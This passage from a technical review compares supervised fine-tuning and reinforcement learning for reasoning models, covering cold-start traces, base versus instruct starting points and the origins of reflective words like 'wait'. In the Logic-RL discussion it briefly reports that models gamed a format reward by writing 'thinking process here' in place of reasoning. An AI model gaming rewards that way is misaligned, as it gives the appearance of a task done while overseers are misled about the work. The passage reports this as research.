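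Yu and colleagues suggest that a weak model often gets every response in a group wrong, which gives GRPO no training signal, and that SFT helps by making some of them right. This is plausible, but their DAPO results don't fit it well. DAPO replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, so SFT should matter less under DAPO if it helps only by producing groups with mixed answers. For Qwen2-VL-2B it mattered more, adding 7.0 points under DAPO and 3.3 under GRPO. Copying traces apparently helped this model, the smallest, in some way that RL on informative questions did not.

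### Why the two experiments disagree

The averages are not comparable because Chen and colleagues included two tests that Yu and colleagues did not use, and scored a test both groups used by a stricter rule. But both groups tested Qwen2-VL-7B on MathVista and MathVision, and their scores for the untrained model are close.

| Test | Experiment | Before training | GRPO | SFT then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
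| MathVista | Chen and colleagues | 61.6 | 59.6 | 43.7 |
| MathVista | Yu and colleagues | 59.4 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| MathVision | Chen and colleagues | 19.2 | 19.8 | 14.7 |
| MathVision | Yu and colleagues | 19.0 | 22.3 | 24.9 |

Adding SFT before GRPO lowered the MathVista score by 16 points in one experiment and raised it by 7 in the other, so the choice of tests cannot explain the conflict.

The amount of copying can't explain the different results either. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B once on each of 25,000 traces. Yu and colleagues trained their model three times on each of about 50,000 traces, roughly six times as much copying, and it still improved.

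Chen and colleagues also selected their 25,000 traces in an unusual way. They ranked the full set by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. In the notation of the SFT loss, the perplexity of a trace of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The researchers kept the traces with the highest perplexity, on the theory that hard examples teach more. These were also the traces least like what the students would have written, so selecting them may have made the results worse. SFT on this set was unstable, and Qwen2-VL-7B collapsed in some runs, so the researchers repeated those runs until the training loss looked normal. But the selection can't be the main cause of the poor results,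 because the 3B model did even worse after SFT on the full set.

Another possible cause is the limit of 800 tokens per response that Chen and colleagues set when testing. A model that has learned to write long hesitations may reach the limit before it answers, and would then score zero however good its reasoning was. In the RL stage, Chen and colleagues sampled four responses per question and ran 49 steps, while Yu and colleagues sampled ten and trained for more than twice as long. A short RL run could explain why the damage lasted, but not what caused it.

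The remaining explanation is the source of the traces, and another project supports it. In *OpenVLThinker*, Deng, Bansal and colleagues (2025) made their first traces much as Chen and colleagues had. A small vision-language model described each image, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 reasoned from the description. After SFT on these traces, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 68.5% to 48.4% on MathVista. Yu and colleagues' SFT, which used questions from several of the same datasets, raised the same model from 67.7% to 71.8% on the same test. Deng and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per response, so a large loss can occur without a tight cap, although some of their model's repetitive responses may still have reached the limit.

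After cleaning the traces and running RL, they had the resulting vision-language model write 5,000 new traces, then fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on those. This time it scored 66.1%, only 2.4 points below its score before fine-tuning. The new set was also smaller and its questions more varied, which might also explain the result, but the result is consistent with the source of the traces mattering most.

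Unlike R1, Qwen2.5-VL received the image as input when it generated its traces, and it belongs to the same model family as the student. None of these experiments separates the effects of these two differences. Yu and colleagues favour model family as the explanation. They compared SFT on their own traces with SFT on traces from a mixture of other sources, and the other traces lowered scores more on three tests of general visual ability. Those tests were not mathematical, so the results are only indirect evidence about the loss of reasoning.

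*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a later survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes a group of methods for closing this gap between expert traces and the student's usual reasoning. Some train the student on its own correct solutions and corrected versions of its failures. Others select, from several teacher responses, the one to which the student assigns the highest probability, which is the reverse of Chen and colleagues' selection.

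The caption problem probably matters too. R1 bases its statements about an image on a description that the student never receives. If the description mentions a detail that the student's vision encoder misses, SFT trains the student to assert that detail anyway. Thousands of such examples could teach it to write confident descriptions that don't depend on the image. This would be pseudo-reasoning in Chen and colleagues' sense, but it would result from how they made the traces, not from copying in general.

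### What a student takes from a trace

If copying transfers only the form of reasoning, it should matter little whether the copied reasoning is right. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They trained separate versions of the model on traces with correct answers, traces with wrong answers, and unchecked traces, then ran GRPO on each version. The scores are averages over the same four tests that Yu and colleagues later used.

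| Traces in the cold start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 48.79 |
| Correct answers only | 49.46 | 50.84 |
| Unchecked | 48.38 | 50.00 |
| Wrong answers only | 45.22 | 48.26 |

Copying traces that all ended in a wrong answer still raised the model's score by five points. The researchers conclude that a model can learn the structure of reasoning whether or not the solution is correct. After RL, however, this model scored slightly below the one that had copied nothing, so RL alone could provide whatever the model had learned from the traces.

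These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. Wei and colleagues scored the untrained 3B model at 56.3% on MathVista, while Chen and colleagues got 61.2% and Yu and colleagues got 61.4%. Details of testing can therefore shift a score by more than the 2.6 points between the best and worst cold starts after RL. Yu and colleagues also followed Wei and colleagues' choice of datasets and used the same two teachers, so the earlier results are not fully independent support for the later ones.

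Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, ran a similar test on text puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by RL alone on each of eight tasks, had the trained models attempt new puzzles, and sorted the traces by whether the answer was correct. Then they returned to the original model, fine-tuned it on either the correct or the incorrect traces, and ran RL again. Compared with RL alone, fine-tuning on incorrect traces changed accuracy in the same direction as fine-tuning on correct ones on every task but one. (Sudoku had no correct traces to compare, because the model never solved a puzzle.) In a follow-up on the number puzzle Countdown, a 7B model ended at 37.5% accuracy with one kind of trace and 40.5% with the other.

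A wrong answer is poor evidence that the steps before it are bad. In one failed trace that Cai and colleagues print, the model tries to make 194 from the numbers 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8. It tries one combination after another, gets all the arithmetic right, comes within one of the target twice, notes each miss, and gives up. The researchers' sorting rule labels this trace wrong, yet nearly everything in it is worth copying. A student model that benefits from such traces may therefore be learning more than their form.

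Cai and colleagues also corrupted the demonstrations more severely by shuffling their best set for each of three tasks, so that each question came with the trace and answer for a different question. Each trace was still well formed and coherent, but RL then achieved almost nothing. On two of the tasks, the reward stalled at a negligible level after 60 to 80 updates.

The researchers print a Countdown response from the model trained on shuffled data that shows form without function as clearly as any in this literature. After several steps of arithmetic, one of them incorrect, the model writes "Wait", states that the result is wrong, returns to an earlier step and tries another number. It reaches 933 and writes that this matches the problem. But its final answer is an expression that has little to do with those steps, uses 36 twice although each number is allowed only once, and equals −1,377.

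A trace about the right question teaches the student to use that question's numbers and conditions, even when the attempt fails. Shuffling traces across questions removes this connection and trains the student to ignore the question. "Form" is therefore too broad a term for what a wrong trace teaches. The student can learn from traces with wrong answers as long as their steps address the question. This would also help explain the trouble with captions, since a trace based on a description relies on information the student doesn't have.

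The two tests used different traces, which weakens the comparison. The wrong traces were short and came from the model's own family, while the shuffled ones were synthetic and often much longer. Shuffling the short traces would have been a better control.

Deng and colleagues cut material from their traces, and the student improved. The traces were wordy and full of unhelpful second thoughts, which the researchers blamed on information lost when the images were described in text. Removing traces longer than 500 words raised the student's MathVista score from 48.4% to 55.0%. Removing the reflection that followed phrases such as "Wait" or "But the question", while keeping the final answer, gave a score of 62.5%.

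If R1's distilled relative made a mistake and corrected it after "Wait", this filter leaves a trace that goes straight from the mistake to the right answer. The student still learned more from the edited traces than from complete ones. Part of the gain must come from length, because cutting reflections also shortens the traces, but the result suggests that these reflections hurt the student's learning. They had helped the distilled model that wrote them, or at least had not harmed it much. On 100 visual questions, that model outperformed an ordinary instruct model of the same size when both worked from the same descriptions.

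Even with the cleaned traces, SFT by itself left the student six points below its starting score of 68.5%. RL then raised it to 65.6%. The student passed its starting score only in the second round of SFT and RL, at 69.4%, and the final model reached 70.2%. Deng and colleagues did not run RL alone for comparison, so it is unknown how much the traces contributed to the 1.7-point gain.

### Copying a search, mistakes included

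Reflection can also be the most valuable part of a demonstration. For their main experiment, Cai and colleagues wrote programs that produced traces with an exact number of backtracks. In each backtrack, the trace enters a wrong branch, marks it as a failure, returns to the last valid decision and continues correctly. In one Countdown example, the program subtracts 47 from 200, marks the result, 153, as wrong, then goes back a step and subtracts 76 instead to reach the target of 124.

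The table shows Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on each puzzle after SFT on such traces and then RL. In ARC-1D, the model infers a rule from examples of how a row of numbers changes.

| Backtracks per trace | ARC-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| 3 (Sudoku: 10) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

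On Countdown, RL without any SFT reached 47.9%. When SFT came first, the model scored below that after training on flawless traces, far above it after traces with one mistake and recovery, and below it again after traces with three. So a cold start can help or hurt the same model on the same task, depending on what the traces contain. Length alone doesn't explain the difference. Traces with one mistake averaged about 800 tokens and flawless ones 109, but traces with three mistakes were nearly as long as those with one and led to far worse results.

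The pattern held for Countdown in four models from the Qwen and Llama families. Sudoku results were more erratic, and the two zeros in the table look like failed training runs, since a 7B model scored 20.8% and 28.0% with the same numbers of backtracks. Developers also have to find the best number of backtracks by trial, and one preparing a model for many kinds of problem could not tune it for each.

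In these demonstrations, a program inserted the same sentence beginning with "Wait" at every dead end, and the student model copied it. The sentence always came between a failed result and a different attempt, so it marked where the search changed direction, and the student copied that change along with the wording.

Wei and colleagues tried a similar-looking method and gained much less. They joined a wrong response to a correct one with a fixed sentence, also beginning with "Wait", that suggested reconsidering the problem from another angle. After SFT, this method averaged 47.39, about the same as the 47.45 from using correct responses from the same teacher. After RL, it averaged 48.72, compared with 50.01 for the correct responses. The joining sentence doesn't identify what went wrong, and the second response starts over without using anything from the first. A student model can learn from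 this to write two solutions, but not when to abandon the first or how much of it to keep.

In another test, Wei and colleagues trained one student on 10,000 correct traces in which the 32B teacher had spontaneously used reflective language, and another on 10,000 traces drawn at random. The student trained on the reflective traces was weaker, so selecting traces for their reflective language did not help. The teacher may have reflected mostly on questions it found difficult, so the two sets probably differed in more than their wording.

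Cai and colleagues also ran a small test outside puzzles. They had a larger model rewrite worked solutions to MATH problems so that each one made an error, recognized it and recovered. After SFT and RL, a model with half a billion parameters scored 25.74% with the rewritten solutions and 20.78% with the originals. Both scores are low and come from a single model, but that model still gained from seeing how to recover from errors, even though the errors were invented after the fact.

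### Why flawless demonstrations can fail

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) gives a mathematical account of the same effect. It represents reasoning as a walk through a graph. The walk goes from a starting point to a fork with $W$ branches, one of which leads to the target. Each branch has $K$ consecutive stages, and each stage has $L$ parallel paths between its two ends. The model chooses each move based only on the previous one and has no information about which branch is correct, so it will often reach a dead end and have to come back.

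Before any fine-tuning, the model chooses evenly among the available moves. SFT then trains it on shortest paths to the target. These contain forward moves only, so the model learns to keep going forward, while its behaviour on the way back stays exactly as it was. To retreat through one stage, it must first cross backwards, which it does with probability $L/(L+1)$, and then leave the stage by the single path that leads further back, with probability $1/(L+1)$. The chance of retreating through a whole branch without turning round is therefore

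$$\left(\frac{L}{(L+1)^2}\right)^K$$

With $L = 5$ and $K = 3$, the chance is about 1 in 373. If the model turns round at any point, it follows its training forward to the same dead end and has to start the retreat again. With 15 stages, the chance is about 1 in 7 trillion.

RL produces a different result because the model generates its own walks and therefore reaches dead ends during training. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each step. Wandering back and forth in a wrong branch lowers the reward, so the model learns to keep going backwards once it has turned back, just as it learns to keep going forwards. Wei and Kim prove that the expected length of its search is proportional to $WK$. For the model trained on shortest paths, the expected length grows roughly as $WL^K$, which is exponential in the length of the branch. In their simulation with 15 branches, 15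 stages and 5 parallel paths, the RL-trained model's expected search length settled at 900 steps.

Another theorem in the paper shows that the problem is the demonstrations rather than SFT itself, although the title contrasts RL with SFT. If SFT uses walks by the RL-trained model, including their dead ends and retreats, the student also learns to search in time proportional to $WK$. This fits the Countdown results, in which including one mistake and recovery in each trace made the cold start help rather than hurt.

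The model is far simpler than a language model. It has no memory of where it has been, and the single rule of continuing in the same direction is enough to solve its task efficiently. Part of the gap also disappears if a separate program stops the walk from making the same move twice. The model trained on shortest paths then needs only about $L$ times as many steps as the RL-trained one.

Wei and Kim cite Chen and colleagues as evidence that SFT can produce uninformative pseudo-reasoning, but their own theorem about copied walks suggests the opposite, since the teacher, R1, was itself trained with RL and its traces should be good ones to learn from. The theorem assumes that teacher and student walk through the same graph, so the student can make every retreat the teacher demonstrates. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the students saw an image while the teacher read a description of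 it. Chen and colleagues also left most of the teacher's explicit retreats out of the main SFT set.

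## The case that instruction tuning does no harm or helps

The experiments with copied traces can't settle whether ordinary instruction tuning is a handicap. A more direct test is to run the same RL on a base model and on the instruct version that its developer released. Several groups have done this since early 2025, mostly as a side experiment. The instruct version usually learned faster. By the end of training, it scored higher in some experiments and lower in others, often by only a few points. One would not expect these results if instruction tuning left RL with little useful behavior to reinforce.

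### The same RL from both versions

Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO on the base and instruct versions of Qwen2-VL-7B without the copied traces that did so much damage. The instruct version averaged 32.5 over their six tests. They report 30.7 for the base version, although its six scores average 30.3. Most of the gap comes from two tests, WeMath (30.5 against 23.2) and DynaMath (15.2 against 11.4). On the other four, the versions were within two points of each other. They conclude that better instruction tuning leads to better reasoning after RL. But part of their evidence is that the newer Qwen2.5-VL models beat the Qwen2-VL ones, and the two generations differ in much more than instruction tuning.

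They also counted four phrases in the models' responses during RL: "wait", "alternatively", "double-check" and "I should check". The instruct models produced such phrases even though nobody had fine-tuned them on R1's traces. So starting from an instruct model at least doesn't prevent RL from producing reflective language.

A text-only experiment contradicts Zhou and colleagues more directly. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is which from what the characters say. The base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B had nearly identical accuracy and reward curves. The base version's responses lengthened faster, but the instruct version was slightly more accurate, so the researchers chose an instruct model for their main run. That model's responses grew from about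 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first thousand steps, and its accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%.

This instruct model's responses grew, while Zhou and colleagues' shrank. The models differ in size and type, but the tasks probably matter as well. In Zhou and colleagues' task, a guess between a box and a desk is right half the time. Xie and colleagues' training puzzles had three to seven characters, and so between 8 and 128 possible answers, which meant guesses were rarely right. Xie and colleagues also kept tightening the rules for the format reward after models earned it without reasoning, for example by writing the phrase "thinking process here" in place of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' format reward would have accepted that phrase.

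The most extensive comparison is in *Search-R1* (2025), which trains models to write search queries as they reason. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the known answer. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of factual questions.

| RL algorithm | Model | Base version after RL | Instruct version after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3% | 32.5% |
| PPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 38.5% |
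| PPO | Qwen2.5-14B | 47.9% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% | 33.6% |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 39.6% |

The researchers report that the instruct versions learned faster and that both versions ended with very similar rewards in training. Their test scores differed more. The 7B base model scored 4.6 points higher than the instruct version under PPO and 4.6 points lower under GRPO, so which version did better depended on the algorithm. The GRPO runs were also prone to collapse, and when one did, the researchers tested its last stable checkpoint. When they sampled one response per question instead of five, which removes the comparison within a group, the 7B base model scored 41.0% instead of 35.0%. That 6-point change is larger than the 4.6-point gap between the two versions.

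Among the 3B models trained with PPO, the base version did better on all three sets of single-fact questions, but the instruct version did better on all four sets that require combining facts from several documents, averaging about 25% to the base version's 17%. An instruct model of the same size had scored 15% on those four sets without RL, when simply given retrieved passages. The 3B base model may therefore have learned little more than to search once and answer, which would make it the more superficial reasoner. The pattern was the same under GRPO, but it didn't appear in the larger models.

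Results from 2026 are no more decisive. In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the base and instruct versions of three models to infer what a user wants before answering a personal question. They report in an appendix that the instruct versions learned faster and finished about 2% ahead, but in their main table the base version scored higher for two of the three models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.457 and the instruct version 0.450, and for Mistral-Small-24B the scores were 0.607 and 0.595. The instruct version of Gemma 3 12B was ahead by 0.579 to 0.575, but two other tables give the base version 0.585. These figures amount to a tie. The reward came from another model that graded each answer against a rubric, so this isn't RL on checkable answers.

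The Mistral result is still informative because Zeng and colleagues found that SFT before RL lowered this model's performance by up to 15 points. Here the developer's own instruct version finished about one point behind on a hundred-point scale. The task was very different, but the result suggests that a few thousand steps of generic SFT are a poor proxy for the training that a released instruct model receives.

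Other comparisons favour the instruct version more clearly. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), a chess study, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B did consistently better than the base version under the same RL. The researchers still ran most of their experiments on the base version because most earlier work had done so. *TableMind* (2025) describes an agent that writes programs to answer questions about tables. The instruct version of the agent earned a higher reward than the base version throughout training, from the start until it levelled off.

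These gaps should be compared with the noise in RL. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) reports 16 pairs of training runs in which the two runs differed only in batch order. The difference in final accuracy within a pair had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Those runs reused a fixed pool of responses instead of sampling new ones, so the figure may not carry over to ordinary GRPO. If it did, researchers would need about 100 pairs of runs to reduce the standard error of a base-versus-instruct gap to one point, whereas the tables in these papers give one result for each version. The faster start is credible because it recurs across tasks and research groups, but a final lead of two points in either direction is too small to interpret.

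### Why instruct models learn faster at first

Yu and colleagues suggested that SFT helps a weak model by giving GRPO more groups with both right and wrong answers, and the same could be true of instruction tuning. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the algorithm samples eight independent responses, the chance of getting at least one right answer and at least one wrong one is

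$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

Suppose a base model is right 2% of the time, partly because it often fails to stop or to put its answer where the grader looks. The chance that all eight responses in a group are wrong is $0.98^8$, or about 85%, so only 15% of groups contain both right and wrong responses. An instruct model that is right 40% of the time gets a mixed group about 98% of the time, so it has more than six times as many groups to learn from for the same number of sampled responses. GRPO gives a lone correct response a large advantage, but this doesn't make up for the 85% of the base model's groups that provide no learning signal.

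The base model's handicap can disappear quickly. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes training the base version of Qwen3-4B with GRPO, sampling eight responses to each of 128 questions at every step. Training accuracy was 7.1% at the first step, so by the formula at most 45% of groups, or about 57 of the 128, could be mixed. By step 50 accuracy had reached 41.3%, and up to 98% of groups could be mixed. After that the base model had no shortage of usable groups. This mechanism should therefore give the instruct model only a temporary lead, which is roughly what the *Search-R1* training curves show.

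If the base model almost never succeeds, RL may be unable to start improving it. At an accuracy of 0.01%, with 128 questions per step, a group containing both right and wrong answers would appear only about once every ten steps. *PEARL* (2026), which trains models to turn verbal descriptions into optimization problems for a solver, reports a similar problem. RL from Qwen3-8B-Base was unstable and gave poor results, which the researchers attribute to the model's trouble with the required format. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct did not need SFT on the task before RL. It averaged 70.4 with RL alone and 69.6 with SFT first, although SFT helped considerably on one of the tests (76.6 against 64.0).

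Average accuracy can overstate how many groups are usable, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is right 2% of the time on half the questions and 78% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 40%, but only about 51% of its groups are mixed. A model that always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the rest produces no mixed groups. Narrowing is therefore still a worry, because an instruct model that gives nearly the same response every time could have a high score and little left to learn from.

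*Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model that handles text and images, compares the entropy on mathematics problems of two candidate starting points for RL. Entropy was 0.19 for a fine-tuned base model and 0.15 for an instruct model that had gone through further pretraining and fine-tuning. The developers judged from experience that they could offset a difference of this size by adjusting the RL settings. In tests with a small model, starting from an instruct model gave better results only on coding. The developers suggest that instruction tuning helps later training where it has added a new skill, and makes little difference where it has only brought out what the base model could already do.

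Developers can also get usable groups by choosing questions to suit the model, instead of by instruction tuning. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes sampling 16 responses to each problem and sorting the problems into those the model always fails, sometimes solves and always solves. When training its model to follow instructions, the Intern-S1 team kept only prompts on which the model succeeded 20% to 80% of the time. At those success rates, at least 83% of groups of eight responses would include both successes and failures.

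Partial credit can have the same effect. *Where to Look* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to move through a scene until it reaches a given viewpoint, without first fine-tuning it on the task. GRPO on single steps raised its success rate only from 2.8% to 3.6%. GRPO on whole attempts, with some reward for getting closer to the target, raised it from 0% to 26.2%. The two methods differ in more than the reward, but the paper attributes the second method's success to the credit for progress, which gives even a nearly random model something to learn from.

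### What developers start from

Published recipes for general-use models usually start RL from a fine-tuned model. DeepSeek-AI used a cold start for R1, even though R1-Zero had worked without one, because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. Olmo 3's 7B reasoning model went through SFT and preference tuning before RL (*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, 2026). Olmo 3's developers also trained RL-Zero versions directly from the base model, chiefly for research.

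*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example, Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from a group of mainly Swiss institutions. Its 8B and 70B models went through general SFT and then SFT on long documents before RL. The RL was short, at 480 steps for the 8B model and 180 for the 70B. Preference tuning came after RL, whereas in Olmo 3 it came before.

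The RL stage relied heavily on what the models had learned during SFT, including the format for submitting each final answer through a dedicated tool. The models could also answer with or without a visible trace, depending on a setting in the prompt. Xu and colleagues ran RL once with traces off and once with a mixture of on and off, and kept the mixture because it performed better. They didn't leave traces on throughout because this produced overlong reasoning that slowed training, and the model rarely called tools while reasoning.

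For tasks with checkable answers, the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly recommends usually starting from an instruct model and adding a short round of SFT only if there would otherwise be nothing to grade during RL.

These are good reasons, but most of them are about convenience. A product has to follow requests, stop when it has finished and use tools correctly, so its developer has little reason to start again from the base model. Starting from a fine-tuned model also saves computation that would otherwise go to groups of eight answers that are all wrong. These advantages exist whether or not a fine-tuned start leads to better reasoning, so the popularity of this approach is weak evidence on that question. R1 and Apertus 1.5 also learned from reasoning traces during SFT, which makes them poor examples of what RL does to an ordinary instruct model.

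### What the scores leave open

Experiments in which the instruct version scores as well as the base version, or better, count against the claim that instruction tuning limits what RL can achieve. They don't test Zhou and colleagues' claim that the traces are empty, because that claim doesn't depend on the instruct version scoring lower.

The argument from mixed groups has the same gap. On a question with two options, guessing produces a mixed group of eight with probability $1 - 2 \times 0.5^8$, or more than 99%. Guessing is therefore almost ideal by this measure, even though the lucky guesses contain nothing worth reinforcing. Mixed groups help a model learn to reason only if its right answers come from better reasoning than its wrong ones. The Intern-S1 developers rewrote some multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank ones to remove the noise from random guessing, apparently with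 this problem in mind.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in one constructed example, RL learns the correct chain of steps only if the starting model already takes the correct step often enough. Below that threshold, training can settle on a worse chain that sometimes happens to reach the right answer. A high score before RL doesn't guarantee that the model is above the threshold. The theorem doesn't establish whether a base model or an instruction-tuned model is the better starting point, since instruction tuning could make the correct step more likely on one task and less likely on another.

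Few of the matched comparisons examined the traces. The chess and table experiments compared the two versions by their scores and rewards. The worked examples in *Search-R1* all come from a 7B base model, so they don't show what the instruct versions wrote. Chen and colleagues counted phrases and found that models with more of them did not necessarily score higher. Xie and colleagues checked which reflective words accompanied correct answers and whether the model could still solve puzzles after small changes to them. They ran those checks only on the model they had trained from an instruct model, not on one trained from a base model.

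Amirizaniani and colleagues did intervene on what both versions wrote. Their models list the user's likely intentions before answering, and the researchers either removed this list or replaced it with an intention taken at random from another question. On questions about art and entertainment, removing the list cut the score of the Qwen2.5-7B model trained from the instruct version from 0.41 to 0.07, and that of the model trained from the base version from 0.43 to 0.06. With a random intention from the same category, the scores were 0.20 and 0.12. Both models' answers apparently depended on the list. But the drop is suspiciously large, since the original instruct model scored 0.29 on such questions without a list, before any RL. The researchers also changed the prompt when they changed the list, and much of the drop may be due to the models not having seen the new prompt in training.

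## The case that reflective reasoning comes from training data, whichever model RL starts from

The matched comparisons leave open whether "base" and "instruct" are the right categories. Another view is that a model's behavior under RL depends mainly on the reasoning patterns in its earlier training text. Those patterns can enter in pretraining, mid-training (a later stage of pretraining on selected data) or fine-tuning, so the label on the starting model is a poor guide to which patterns it has learned. On this view, RL makes some patterns more common and others rarer, but seldom creates new ones. If so, RL should bring out reflection in an instruct model trained on long reasoning traces, but not in a base model trained without them.

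### Reflection in base models

Two months after DeepSeek-AI announced R1-Zero, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The same group's earlier pilot study had found reflective words in the base models others were using to replicate R1-Zero, but had not covered DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers gave the model 500 questions from MATH with R1-Zero's prompt, and it produced a fair number of self-reflections before any RL. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it starts a calculation, writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows, which simplifies to $n(n+1)/2$.

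RL made R1-Zero reflect more often than its base model on the same questions, but the base model already reflected, so this is a smaller change than the "aha moment" suggests. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists several other groups that found reflection in base models, including Gandhi and colleagues, who studied the Qwen2.5 family in *Cognitive Behaviors That Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025).

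Liu and colleagues also found that some base models behave much like fine-tuned ones. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question when given only the question, without instructions. On MATH-500 (a standard set of 500 MATH problems), Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% this way and 0.0% with R1-Zero's prompt. Its developers had included question-and-answer data from a chat model in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers joined each question and its answer into continuous text. "Zero-RL from Qwen2.5" may therefore start from a model that has already had something close to SFT. The gap between 69% and zero also means that a low score before RL can reflect an unsuitable prompt more than a lack of ability. In RL runs from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the prompt determined the starting accuracy, but with suitable training questions, the runs ended near 40% on average over five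 tests whichever prompt they used.

To test the effect of training data directly, the researchers ran the same RL on three versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The original gained very little. A version with further pretraining on mathematical text gained much more, as did one with additional training on joined questions and answers. This shows that a model's training data can limit what RL achieves. The result is weaker evidence about reflection, because the extra text also taught the model mathematics.

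### The history of "wait"

Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. Their collection covers 120 released or final models. They sampled solutions, mainly to MATH-500 problems, and counted how often the word appeared per 1,000 tokens, treating rates below 0.05 as near absence.

Their main result concerns 18 zero-RL runs from nine base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". RL raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the word still almost never appeared. By contrast, when models without the word were trained on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 began using it, typically three or four times per 1,000 tokens. The table gives some of the cases.

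| Starting model | Further training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | RL (*SimpleRL-Zoo*) | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | RL (General-Reasoner) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
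| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT on traces (OpenThinker) | 74.8% → 79.9% | 0 → 4.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | RL | 42.0% → 45.9% | under 0.01 → under 0.01 |
| Olmo 3 7B base | RL (RL-Zero) | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The clearest contrast is between the two models derived from Qwen2.5-32B. Their final scores are within two points of each other, but one writes "wait" about once every 300 tokens, while Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote it four times in 2.4 million. Whatever Open-Reasoner-Zero learned from RL, it didn't depend on using this word. The very low starting score in the first row is partly due to a prompt that didn't suit the base model.

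Because Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from every training stage, researchers can trace more closely when the model starts using "wait". During ordinary pretraining, the word appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, which included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03, and nearly nine in ten occurrences opened a sentence. By the time the base model was finished, the rate was already 4.94. An experimenter who started from that base model and saw "wait" become more frequent during RL could easily conclude that RL had taught the model to reconsider. Kou and colleagues caution that they can date changes only to whole training stages, and they did not remove the reasoning traces from the mid-training data to test whether "wait" would still appear.

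The one exception among the 18 runs is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after RL it wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The researchers suggest that the word was latent in the base model, whose pretraining included a large share of synthetic and reasoning data. The rate reached only 0.03 in their own RL run from the same base model, and 0.04 when General-Reasoner's recipe was applied to the 14-billion-parameter version, so neither the model nor the recipe was enough by itself.

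A rough calculation helps explain both outcomes. If responses average 500 tokens, a word that appears once in 434,190 tokens turns up in about one response in 870. A run that samples 512 responses per step will produce it roughly every other step. RL then has some chance to reinforce the word, but only when the responses containing it score higher than the others in their groups, and a few early failures could eliminate it. With Olmo 3's base model, almost any response of a few hundred tokens gives RL that chance.

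Kou and colleagues report that RL didn't produce "wait" in instruct models that lacked it either, with a rate below 0.01 at all eight checkpoints they examined. This is weaker evidence than the 18 zero-RL runs, because their tables include only one GRPO run from an instruct model. That run started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and gained just four points, so RL had little effect of any kind. RL didn't restore the word in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, either. The 7B base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. SFT removed the word, and it didn't return during preference tuning or the RL on checkable answers that followed.

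OpenThinker's result suggests the opposite. Its developers fine-tuned an instruct model on reasoning traces, and the model went from never using "wait" to using it often. Its earlier instruction tuning didn't stop it from learning to use the word once the training data contained it.

### When RL removes what the data supplied

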